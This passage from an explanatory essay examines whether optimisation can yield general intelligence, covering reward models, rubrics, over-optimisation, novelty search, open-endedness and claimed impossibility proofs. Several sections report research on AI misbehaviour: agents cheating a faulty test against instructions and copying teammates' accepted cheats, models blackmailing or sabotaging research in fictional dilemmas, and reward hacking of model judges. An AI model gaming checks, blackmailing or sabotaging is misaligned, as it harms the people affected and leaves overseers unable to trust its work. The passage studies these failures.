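To keep their conclusion, Jaeger and colleagues have to explain why the regress stops for animals but cannot stop for a trained network. They answer that animals have goals of their own. A defender of optimisation can concede this difference and say that a model gets its goals from its users. For example, a head teacher who asks a model about falling attendance supplies the concern that makes some facts relevant and others not. The defender then has to give up the claim that such a model would find anything worth investigating if nobody had ever wanted anything from it.

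### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller challenge the idea that a model can learn meaning by predicting text. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

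Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus has no idea what a coconut or a rope is, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often used to say. A may accept this reply, but only because she assumes someone meant it. Finally, a bear attacks A. She has a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon, but the octopus has nothing useful to say.

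The argument behind the story is:

1. Meaning links expressions to communicative intents, which concern something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only form, which is the observable marks or sounds of language.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information for a learner to work out the link.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning.

The second premise is no longer true of most leading models. Their developers also train them on pictures with captions, people's judgements of their answers, and the results of running code. Bender and Koller say that their argument does not cover such training, and that a learner could pick up some meaning from it. They also say that a model trained only on Java code should not be able to work out what a program does. But real collections of code include tests that list inputs and expected outputs, and they accept that a learner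 equipped to interpret those tests would have part of the link between code and what it does.

The dispute about the third premise is deeper. Bender and Koller think more text would not help, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a learner that has found a rule doesn't need to memorise every case. Someone who knows how to replace the last letter of a string with the next one can do it in an alphabet she has never seen, and GPT-5.4's results in a scrambled alphabet suggest that it has learned something similar. Text also contains a lot of information about the world. Messages about catapults would mention that a slack rope won't throw anything and that coconuts are heavy, and a good predictor could use those facts to spot a fault in A's design. But it might still be unable to pick out a coconut from a pile of fruit,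 which is one of the abilities Bender and Koller have in mind.

They also predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. When they gave A's plea about the bear to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice in reply to such a message. Anyone who still thinks these models lack meaning can point to a harder test or stop treating good answers as evidence of understanding.

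Bender and Koller consider the second option in the case of translation. Some systems learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without examples of translated sentences. They write that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, it would follow that accurate translation does not require understanding. The same reasoning could apply to legal advice or literary criticism. That would protect their definition of meaning, but they could no longer use the definition to predict that a machine will be unable to do the work. Their opponents, in turn, could not infer from the quality of the work that the machine understands it in Bender and Koller's sense.

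## Objectives learned from human judgement

People can often say which of two interpretations of a poem is better, even if they could never define a good one. When AI developers can't write down an objective, their main practical response is to use this ability. They train a reward model on many thousands of such choices and use its scores as the objective.

LaCroix and Bengio, who compared moral judgement to translation, also note that an optimiser bound by explicit rules tends to finish at the edge of what they allow, so a small mistake in the rules can do a lot of harm. For example, a company that maximises profit usually stops at the limit of some law, which is why it would earn more if the law were repealed. A learned score doesn't rely on explicit rules, but it can still contain errors that an optimiser will find.

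### From choices to a score

A reward model takes a question and one answer and produces a number, r. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, converts the numbers for two answers into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. If A scores 1 more than B, it is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Adding 10 to every score would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between the scores.

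Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives high probabilities to the choices people made. The loss on each choice is minus the logarithm of its probability, as in next-word prediction. If 73 out of 100 people prefer A to B, the average loss is lowest when A scores about 1 more than B. The reward model is a neural network, so it can score answers that nobody has compared. Developers need this because a language model produces new answers throughout training.

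### Majorities that run in a circle

The formula assumes that a single scale lies behind everyone's choices and treats disagreement as random variation around it. This can fail even when every rater is perfectly consistent. Suppose three people rank three wedding speeches:

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | A | B | C |
| Omar | B | C | A |
| Tess | C | A | B |

Mia and Tess prefer A to B, Mia and Omar prefer B to C, and Omar and Tess prefer C to A. Each preference has a two-to-one majority, and together the three preferences form a cycle.

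To give a majority of this size its true probability of 2/3, the winning speech must score ln 2, or 0.693, more than the loser. The three differences would then add up to 2.079. But they must add up to zero, whatever the scores are:

[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0

So no scores fit the votes exactly. The slope of the loss with respect to r(A) is the number of votes the formula predicts for A minus the number A received, and the loss is lowest when the two numbers are equal for every speech. Each speech received three of the six votes in its two comparisons, which is what the formula predicts if every probability is 0.5. The best fit therefore gives all three speeches the same score.

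Three raters who liked all the speeches equally and chose at random would tend to produce the same scores, so developers can't tell disagreement from indifference by looking at the scores. Collecting more votes in the same proportions would not help. Developers could train a separate reward model for each rater, much as several utility functions can represent values that have no common scale, but they would still have to decide whose preferred speech to reward.

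### Rubrics and model judges

Comparisons are expensive to collect, and a vote for one answer doesn't say what was good about it. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, note that reward models trained on comparisons often pick up superficial features, such as an answer's length or formatting. They used rubrics instead. A rubric is a list of criteria for one particular question, and a second language model acts as the judge that applies it. If c is 1 for a criterion that the answer meets and 0 otherwise, and w is the criterion's weight, the reward is:

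r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Training on checkable answers is the special case of scoring by criteria in which the only criterion is that the answer matches the known result. Gunjal and colleagues had a model write 7 to 20 criteria for each open-ended question. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those for avoiding a common mistake 0.9.

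Suppose someone asks about sudden chest pain, and a short rubric has one criterion of each kind. The essential one is to tell the person to call an ambulance. The others are to ask about further symptoms, use plain language and avoid false reassurance. An answer that does everything except mention the ambulance scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66, which is far too high for such a dangerous answer. Giving the essential criterion a larger weight would reduce the problem, but somebody would have to foresee the problem first. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating out of ten. This avoids fixed weights, but makes it harder to see how the judge reached its rating.

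They compared several training signals on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations for which physicians wrote the scoring criteria. The trained models learned from about 3,500 of the conversations and were scored on 1,000 others:

| Training signal | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
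| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The model-written rubrics did about as well as the human ones, but only when the model had a good answer to work from, so some of the human judgement came from the reference answer instead of the rubric. HealthBench also favours this kind of training because it uses rubrics itself. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with an answer key, provides better evidence that the models learned more than how to satisfy a judge. Training with rubrics improved accuracy on that test by up to 7% relative to training on the judge's rating alone.

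Such independent evidence is harder to find for work without an answer key. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) used rubrics to train models to plan research, and machine learning experts preferred the resulting plans overall. The paper also reports that the plans became more complicated and that comparing them can be "quite subjective". Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts' preference was itself a proxy for whether the research would succeed.

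### Goodhart's law

Reward models and rubrics may measure quality well until a model trains on them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops working well once people aim at it. Machine-learning researchers call it over-optimisation when the score keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure stalls or falls.

Random error explains part of this. Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve with the same spread. The answer with the highest score is probably good, but error has probably raised its score too. On average, half of its lead over a typical answer comes from quality and half from error. The score therefore overstates the answer's quality, but choosing answers with higher scores would still give better answers on average.

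In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, because human judgements were too expensive for their experiment. They called it the gold model and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller proxy models on these labels, optimised a language model against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score continued to rise.

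One of their methods, called best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gain in the gold score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the selected answers differ from what the original model would normally write. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly over-optimisation cancels the gain. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing from 6 answers gains 0.74 and choosing from 150 gains 1.00, but choosing from 22,000 gains only 0.75. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted their results up to 60,000.

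Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, described by the formula R = d(α − β ln d). Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the gold score. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point had the same effect as stopping training early. Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in these methods too.

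More data allows more optimisation before this happens, though the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training allows. Once K exceeds about ln M, further optimisation risks making the answers worse. If K is always large enough, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises √ln M from 2.63 to 3.72, so a thousand times as much data increases the gain by 41%.

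The formula has no ceiling, although a critic could call the result a performance limit. It also describes improvement from a fixed starting model, and developers can start again from the improved model and collect comparisons of its answers. A more basic limitation of both experiments is that the gold model that measured success also supplied the labels. The experiments therefore show how a proxy departs from its source, but not whether the source's judgements are good.

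Rubrics have the same weakness, partly because they are lists of explicit rules like the ones LaCroix and Bengio warned about. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes cases where a poor answer received full reward because a model-written rubric had left out an essential criterion. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compared the judge used in training with a stronger one and found that models learned to satisfy the training judge without writing better answers. Ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step reduced the problem, presumably because a trick that satisfied one criterion was no longer rewarded every time.

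*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Biases include a preference for long answers and for answers that agree with the user. Averaging over many judgements removes the noise but leaves any bias the judges share. If a judge adds a point for length, a model can gain that point on every question by writing longer answers, which may be easier than writing better ones.

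### Cheating that a check accepts

Reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how work is graded, also happens on checkable tasks. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little human direction. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The agent could submit correct code, report the test, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer needed to pass the test. The instructions forbade cheating.

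In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of submitted code. Among agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where no code carried an "accepted" label, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

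Some agents cheated without seeing an example. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system accepted code if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 when he didn't tell them. He thinks the agents took acceptance as permission, although those who saw a teammate cheat also learned a method that worked.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to specify good work with rules and a score. The agents had the rule in their instructions, but many followed the check instead. But Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in training may partly explain the difference. The rates may differ in ordinary work, because all his tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and he planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

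### Whether good behaviour carries over

No set of human judgements can cover every situation a general AI would meet, so a learned objective is useful only if it generalises to new cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this at Anthropic with fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by committing blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them.

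Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which it had behaved well, and the rate fell only to 15%. Selecting the examples with the preference model, a reward model that Anthropic used in its ordinary training, worked even worse. The researchers think the preference model was poor at identifying appropriate behaviour in such situations. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and adding more of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

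In a very different set of examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas that resembled the test, and the model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. The most important step was having Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should act. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

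The objective here came from written principles that a model interpreted case by case, rather than from a formula or a tally of votes. This suggests that a specification can be useful without being complete. However, Kutasov and colleagues don't believe these methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a reward when its training encourages this.

Other Anthropic researchers are less optimistic about alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as people intend. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that this training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. This could weaken any objective that depends on judging a model's reasons, since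 a judge can score only the reasons it can see.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found better transfer in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, in which AI agents devised training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These failures already had good public benchmarks, so the result is weak evidence about failures that nobody can yet measure. The three accounts are compatible if transfer depends on what the examples teach. The first dilemmas that Kutasov and colleagues used showed the right action in nearly the right setting, yet the behaviour transferred poorly.

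### Good judgement or approval

A reward model learns from people's choices, so it will also learn their mistakes. If answer A confidently gives the wrong dose of a medicine, answer B hesitantly gives the right one, and 73 of 100 hurried raters prefer A, the Bradley-Terry formula will give A a reward about 1 higher than B's. Using 10,000 hurried raters would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate. The raters' choices are evidence of what looks good to them, which matches what is good only where they judge correctly.

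The medical example has a fairly clear solution. Pharmacists could do the rating, or the raters could have more time and a reference book. Researchers could also check the learned score against later outcomes, such as whether patients recovered. If the reward model gave higher scores to answers that led to worse outcomes, they would know it had learned to predict the raters' approval rather than the quality of the answers.

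There is no measure of whether a reading of a poem is good, as a recovery rate is for a medical treatment. Perhaps a good reading is one that careful, well-read people would accept after discussing it. If so, a reward model that predicted their considered views would capture good judgement as well as anything could. Someone would still have to choose the readers and decide how long they should argue. Learning the objective makes the specification problem smaller, because choosing good judges is easier than defining a good reading, but the choice of judges is still a value judgement that can't be learned from the training data.

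Learning an objective from human judgement also assumes that judges can recognise a good answer. This is reasonable for a wedding speech or a summary. It is less safe for an original idea, which may look like a mistake to everyone who has learned the existing standards. A reward model trained on their past choices would probably give such an idea a low score.

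## Search without a fixed objective

Judges can miss the value of an original idea. The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that ambitious projects of every kind face a similar problem, because rewarding whatever looks closest to a goal often leads away from it, even when everyone knows exactly what the goal is.

### Stepping stones

Microwave ovens came out of research on radar. Someone who wanted such an oven a century ago and paid engineers to heat food slightly faster each year would probably have ended up with a very good stove. Radar was a stepping stone to the microwave oven but looked nothing like one, so it would have scored zero for heating food. Stanley and Lehman, in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, use the example of rock and roll, which grew out of jazz and blues although nobody in the early twentieth century was aiming for it or could have predicted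 it.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call an objective deceptive when following it leads a search into a dead end. Their example is a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you try to pull your fingers out. To get free, you first have to push your fingers together, which seems to trap them more firmly. They expect deception to get worse as goals become more ambitious, because more of the necessary steps will look irrelevant or counterproductive.

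Deception is closer to a specification limit on the training objective. In the finger trap, it may be impossible to write down a score that keeps rising along a path to the goal. Deception is not an expressibility limit, because anyone can state the goal and check whether they have reached it.

### Novelty search in a maze

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards behaviour that is new. They tested it on simulated robots in mazes. A small neural network steered each robot, and an evolutionary program improved the networks by copying the highest-scoring ones with random changes. Novelty search replaces only the score:

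1. Run each robot for a fixed time and record where it stops.
2. Compare that point with the stopping points of the current robots and of an archive of earlier robots that were unusual when they appeared.
3. Calculate the robot's novelty, ρ, as the average distance to its k nearest neighbours among those points: ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k.
4. Add the robot to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold.
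5. Breed from the most novel robots and repeat.

Suppose robot A stops in a dead end 20 units from the exit, and its three nearest neighbours are 1, 2 and 3 units away. Robot B stops 150 units from the exit in an unexplored corridor, and its nearest neighbours are 40, 50 and 60 units away. A search guided by distance to the exit would breed from A. Novelty search scores each robot by its average distance from those neighbours, so A gets 2, B gets 50, and the search would breed from B. The experiment used squared distances, which would widen the gap. The program checks whether a robot has reached the exit only so that it can end the search.

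Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with a search that rewarded robots for stopping near the exit and, in two of the mazes, with one that assigned scores at random. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the exit:

| Maze | Novelty | Distance to exit | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not tested |

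Novelty search took 18,274 attempts on average to solve the medium maze, compared with 56,334 for the search guided by distance to the exit. The hard maze had dead ends close to the exit, where robots rewarded for approaching it got stuck, and the distance-guided search did no better there than random selection. Novelty search also did better with a simulated two-legged robot. Its walkers covered 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres when the score was distance walked.

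The open maze result shows a serious limitation of novelty search. With two walls missing, a robot could stop somewhere new by wandering into empty space, without learning anything about the maze. Most problems outside a laboratory have far more room for pointless novelty. Lehman and Stanley do not claim that novelty search is better in general, and they suggest using an ordinary objective to refine what it finds.

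### Inventing the problems as well

A maze also limits what a search can discover, so Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, built a system that invents obstacle courses while it trains two-legged robots to cross them. POET starts with one flat course and one untrained walker. It makes new courses by randomly altering existing ones, for example by widening a gap or raising a stump. It discards any that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers and gives priority to the most novel of the rest. Each walker trains on its own course, but POET regularly tests the walkers on one another's courses. If a walker does better on a course than the one training there, POET replaces the one training there with a copy of the better walker.

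These transfers produced some unexpected stepping stones. One walker had learned to cross flat ground in a crouch. POET moved a copy of it to a course with small stumps, where it kept tripping until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then transferred the upright walker back to the flat course, where further training brought its score to 349. The original crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

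Wang and colleagues took five difficult courses that POET had solved and trained new walkers directly on each. A walker needed 230 points to pass, and the best of the 25 attempts scored 39.6. Walkers lost 100 points for falling, so they learned to stop in front of an obstacle and stay there. Training on a planned series of increasingly hard courses worked for many of the easier targets but not for the hardest ones. When the researchers turned off transfers, POET solved no courses in its hardest category.

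The comparison favours POET because every target was a course it had already generated and solved. Wang and colleagues accept that it cannot guarantee a solution to a course chosen in advance. Although the sequence of courses has no fixed goal, POET still uses ordinary optimisation to train each walker on a fixed reward, mostly for moving forward.

### Clune's case against a reward for general intelligence

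Jeff Clune, one of POET's creators, proposes using this approach to produce general AI, which he roughly defines as AI at least as smart as people. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) describes "AI-generating algorithms" that would design their own networks, learning methods and training environments. Clune considers designing the environments the hardest part.

Clune thinks it is unrealistic to reward environments for making the agents in them more intelligent, partly because there is no agreed definition or measure of intelligence. Even a perfect measure would be of little use at the start. He borrows an example from Stanley and Lehman, in which someone tries to breed human intelligence from bacteria by selecting those that do best on IQ tests. The bacteria would all score zero, so the test wouldn't show which to keep. Later in the search, the measure would probably reward improvements that led to a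 dead end.

Clune proposes instead to generate an ever-growing variety of environments, and expects general intelligence to emerge as a solution to some of them. People would not need to define it because they would recognise it when it appeared. His main evidence is biological evolution, which produced human minds without aiming for them. But evolution needed an enormous amount of time and a whole planet, and Clune leaves open whether the process could be shortened enough to run on a computer.

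The bacteria example is convincing for a search that starts from almost nothing, but less so for language models, which already do well on many tests of reasoning. Clune accepts that training towards a chosen target can work when the learner is not too far from it. Next-word prediction also avoids the problem of the flat score, because the model can learn something from every word even though the objective doesn't measure intelligence. So some objective may still lead to general intelligence, even without a usable reward for it.

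Clune's proposal also needs an objective for choosing which environments to keep. He calls the choice of this objective a "wide open question". His most promising suggestion is to reward an environment if agents trained in earlier environments learn it faster than beginners do, but still have something to learn.

### What makes a system open-ended

Researchers call systems such as POET open-ended, meaning that they keep producing new things. (An open-ended task, by contrast, is one without an answer key.) In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) call a process open-ended for an observer if, at any time, it will later produce something the observer considers new. They point out that this includes trivial cases, such as a program that sets itself the goal of counting to ever larger numbers, if the observer considers each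 number new.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, add that the observer must be able to learn from what the system produces. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items, and let E stand for the average. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

- Novelty: for any t and any T > t, there is a later item T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
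- Learnability: for any t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Suppose an engineering student watches a system design aircraft and tries to predict its later designs. After she has seen ten designs, her average error is 3 for the twentieth and 5 for the fortieth, because later designs differ more from those she has seen. After she has seen thirty, her error for the fortieth falls to 2, because she has learned from the extra designs. If this pattern continues, the system is open-ended for her. It would not be open-ended for a mouse, which could learn nothing from the designs, or for an alien engineer who could already predict them all.

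The learnability condition excludes a television that keeps switching to a random new pattern of static, because past patterns don't help the observer predict the next one. Counting fails the novelty condition once the observer has worked out the rule. But the observer decides which errors matter, so the definition still depends on a judgement about what is interesting.

By this definition, a system with a fixed objective can be open-ended. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, which trained to win a game whose rules never change. Its successive versions surprised expert players, who also improved by studying its moves. POET qualifies only for a while, because it will run out of novelty once its walkers can cross every terrain its settings allow.

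Hughes and colleagues argued that the language models of 2024 were not open-ended, because they trained on fixed datasets that an observer could in principle learn to predict. They also expected the gains from scaling up such training to level off soon. OpenAI's later loss figures show no levelling off, though better methods may explain this as well as scale. Many models now learn from their own attempts at problems, which weakens the claim that their data is fixed.

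### Language models that evolve programs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve combines a language model with evolutionary search. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the language model edits some of the better programs found so far, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. These edits are more like a programmer's changes than random mutations. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system also balances performance against variety in features such as a program's length. This can preserve an unusual program that isn't the best so far but might lead to a better one.

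The score depends on the problem. For matrix multiplication, a basic operation on grids of numbers, *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes an evaluator that runs each program and records the fewest multiplications in any method the program finds, and how often the program succeeds. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for 38 of 54 grid sizes and improved on it for 14. For multiplying two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers, it found a method that uses 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's method twice.

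*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) concerns how quickly the work of multiplying two grids of numbers grows as the grids get larger. Each candidate program ran for about five hours and produced an upper limit on that growth rate, and a smaller limit earned a better score. The researchers then checked the final result separately in exact arithmetic. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that also selects programs by score. The system reportedly matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

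All of these searches have a fixed objective. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to a problem in geometry, warns that AlphaEvolve "optimizes whatever objective is measured by the harness", meaning the user's scoring program. Writing that program can take most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions, so people were still framing the problems.

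AlphaEvolve therefore supports Stanley and Lehman's advice to preserve a variety of stepping stones, but not to abandon objectives. Its successes have also been on tasks whose results can be checked. For other tasks, Hughes and colleagues suggest using a language model in place of a human observer to judge what people would find new and interesting. A search guided by such a model could learn to exploit the model's mistakes, as happens when other models are used as judges.

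### Two networks that draw the same skull

Open-ended search may also affect what a network learns internally. On the website Picbreeder, visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from a set of 15, and the site then produced variations on them. A small neural network generated each picture by taking the position of a pixel and returning its colour. Visitors had no common target, and someone breeding an egg might notice a teapot and pursue that instead. They discovered thousands of images, including a skull.

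In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the skull network with random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same picture. The copy's output was effectively identical, but its internal workings were very different. The evolved network established the skull's left-right symmetry early and used the same features for both sides. In the copy, earlier layers contained unrelated patterns, and the symmetry appeared only at the final layer. Adjusting one weight in the evolved network could change the size of the mouth or make the skull wink, whereas similar adjustments to the copy produced meaningless distortions.

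Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same disorder, and that it makes them worse at learning new things and at being creative. In their example, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. This suggests that it used different methods to add different things. The researchers accept that such errors become rarer in larger models, but argue that the disorder could remain even when the answers are right.

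The skull networks show that two networks can have the same score but differ greatly in how easily they could be adapted. They are weak evidence about language models, which are much larger and train on varied text rather than one picture. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of having no fixed target. The evolved network had grown from simpler ones, and people had repeatedly selected its ancestors for pictures they found interesting, whereas the copy was trained from a random start to reproduce a finished image. Kumar and colleagues don't blame gradient descent itself, and suggest that it might produce less disorder if researchers used it to search for novelty.

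### Whether novelty is an objective

A defender of optimisation can object that novelty search does have an objective, since it breeds from the robots with the highest ρ. Lehman and Stanley agree that it "explicitly maximizes novelty". *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) calls exploration a "necessary objective" for open-ended learning.

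The reply is that novelty does not specify what the search should produce. A robot that reaches the exit scores well because no other robot has stopped there, and a second robot that stopped there would score much lower. The ranking changes as the archive grows, so no robot is permanently the best. Each round of breeding optimises for novelty, but no round selects robots for reaching the exit.

Both sides are right about the mechanism, but it is a problem for the critics' first premise, that deep learning can master only problems that take the form of an objective, whether or not novelty counts as an objective. If it does, the robots mastered a maze by training on an objective that didn't include reaching the exit. If it doesn't, researchers can train neural networks without an objective.

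Search without a fixed objective still requires someone to decide which differences matter. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the exit, robots in different parts of the maze looked alike, and success in the hard maze fell from 39 of 40 runs to 11. The description did not need to be detailed, though, since recording only a robot's final position worked about as well as recording 200 points along its route.

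Choosing a description is easy for a maze, where position obviously matters. It would be much harder for interpretations of a poem, because a program could keep producing new but worthless readings, just as a robot could keep wandering outside the open maze.

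## Claimed proofs that optimisation cannot yield general intelligence

Most critics of optimisation point to kinds of problems it seems to handle badly, such as interpreting a poem. A few claim to have proved that optimisation, or machine learning of any kind, can never produce general intelligence. A valid proof would settle the question without any evidence about how well AI systems perform.

A proof applies only to things that satisfy its assumptions. The theorems about Markov rewards, for example, are sound, but they concern one way of writing an objective. One way to check a broader claim is to ask whether its proof would also apply to people. Everyone in this debate accepts that people are generally intelligent, so an argument that implies otherwise contains a mistake.

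### Ibias's theorems on forgetting

A neural network that has learned to recognise birds may become useless at it after training only on cars. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and first described it in 1989 as an abrupt and drastic loss of earlier learning. Ibias argues that every optimiser with adjustable weights (parameters) must forget in this way, and so cannot become generally intelligent.

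His formal definition is much broader than the original description. Let M be the mapping from inputs to answers that a system has learned from a set of inputs L. The system then trains on a new set L′, which has no inputs in common with L, and ends up with a mapping M′. It has catastrophically forgotten if

M′(L) ≠ M(L)

By this definition, any change to the model's answers on the old inputs counts as catastrophic forgetting, even a tiny one. Correcting an old mistake while learning something new would also count.

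Theorem 1 assumes two different optimisation problems, with training sets L and L′. The weights w solve the first and the weights w′ solve the second. The theorem states that the two mappings agree on both training sets if and only if the weights are identical:

M_w(x) = M_w′(x) for every input x in L or L′ ⇔ w = w′

Models with different weights can give identical answers. Consider the model f(x) = w₁·w₂·x. Suppose L contains the input 1, with the correct answer 2, and L′ contains the input 3, with the correct answer 6. The weights (1, 2) solve both problems, and so do the weights (2, 1), because both pairs double every input. Large networks have many such equivalent sets of weights, because swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, reorders the weights without changing any answer.

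The proof of Theorem 1 assumes that different weights always give different mappings, and that different mappings give different answers to every input. Both assumptions are false. A counterexample to the second is the pair of functions 2x and x², which are different but both give 4 when x is 2.

Theorem 3 states that a weighted optimiser that trains on L and then on L′, for a different problem, will catastrophically forget. The proof assumes that the system learned something, so its answers on L′ changed. It then supposes that the answers on L stayed the same and infers from Theorem 1 that the weights did too, which would be a contradiction. But Theorem 1 requires agreement on both sets, and the proof already assumes disagreement on L′. So Theorem 3 would not follow even if Theorem 1 were true.

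A model with two weights shows that Theorem 3 is false as well as unproved. Let f(x) = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂, with both weights starting at zero. The old data consist of the input (1, 0), with the correct answer 2, and the new data consist of the input (0, 1), with the correct answer 3. If the loss is the squared error, its slopes are:

2(f(x) − y)x₁ for w₁, and 2(f(x) − y)x₂ for w₂

On the old data x₂ is zero, so w₂ stays at 0, and one step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 moves w₁ from 0 to 2. On the new data x₁ is zero, so w₁ stays at 2 and w₂ moves from 0 to 3. The final weights, (2, 3), still give 2 on the old input, so the model has learned a new task by ordinary optimisation without forgetting the old one, even by Ibias's definition.

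Forgetting occurs when the old and new data depend on the same weights. Suppose the new input is (1, 1) instead, still with the correct answer 3. Starting from (2, 0), one step with a step size of 0.25 moves the weights to (2.5, 0.5). This makes the new answer right but changes the old one from 2 to 2.5. The weights (2, 1) give the right answer to both examples, and gradient descent would approach them if it trained on the two together. The old answer changed because training left out the old example, which optimisation does not require.

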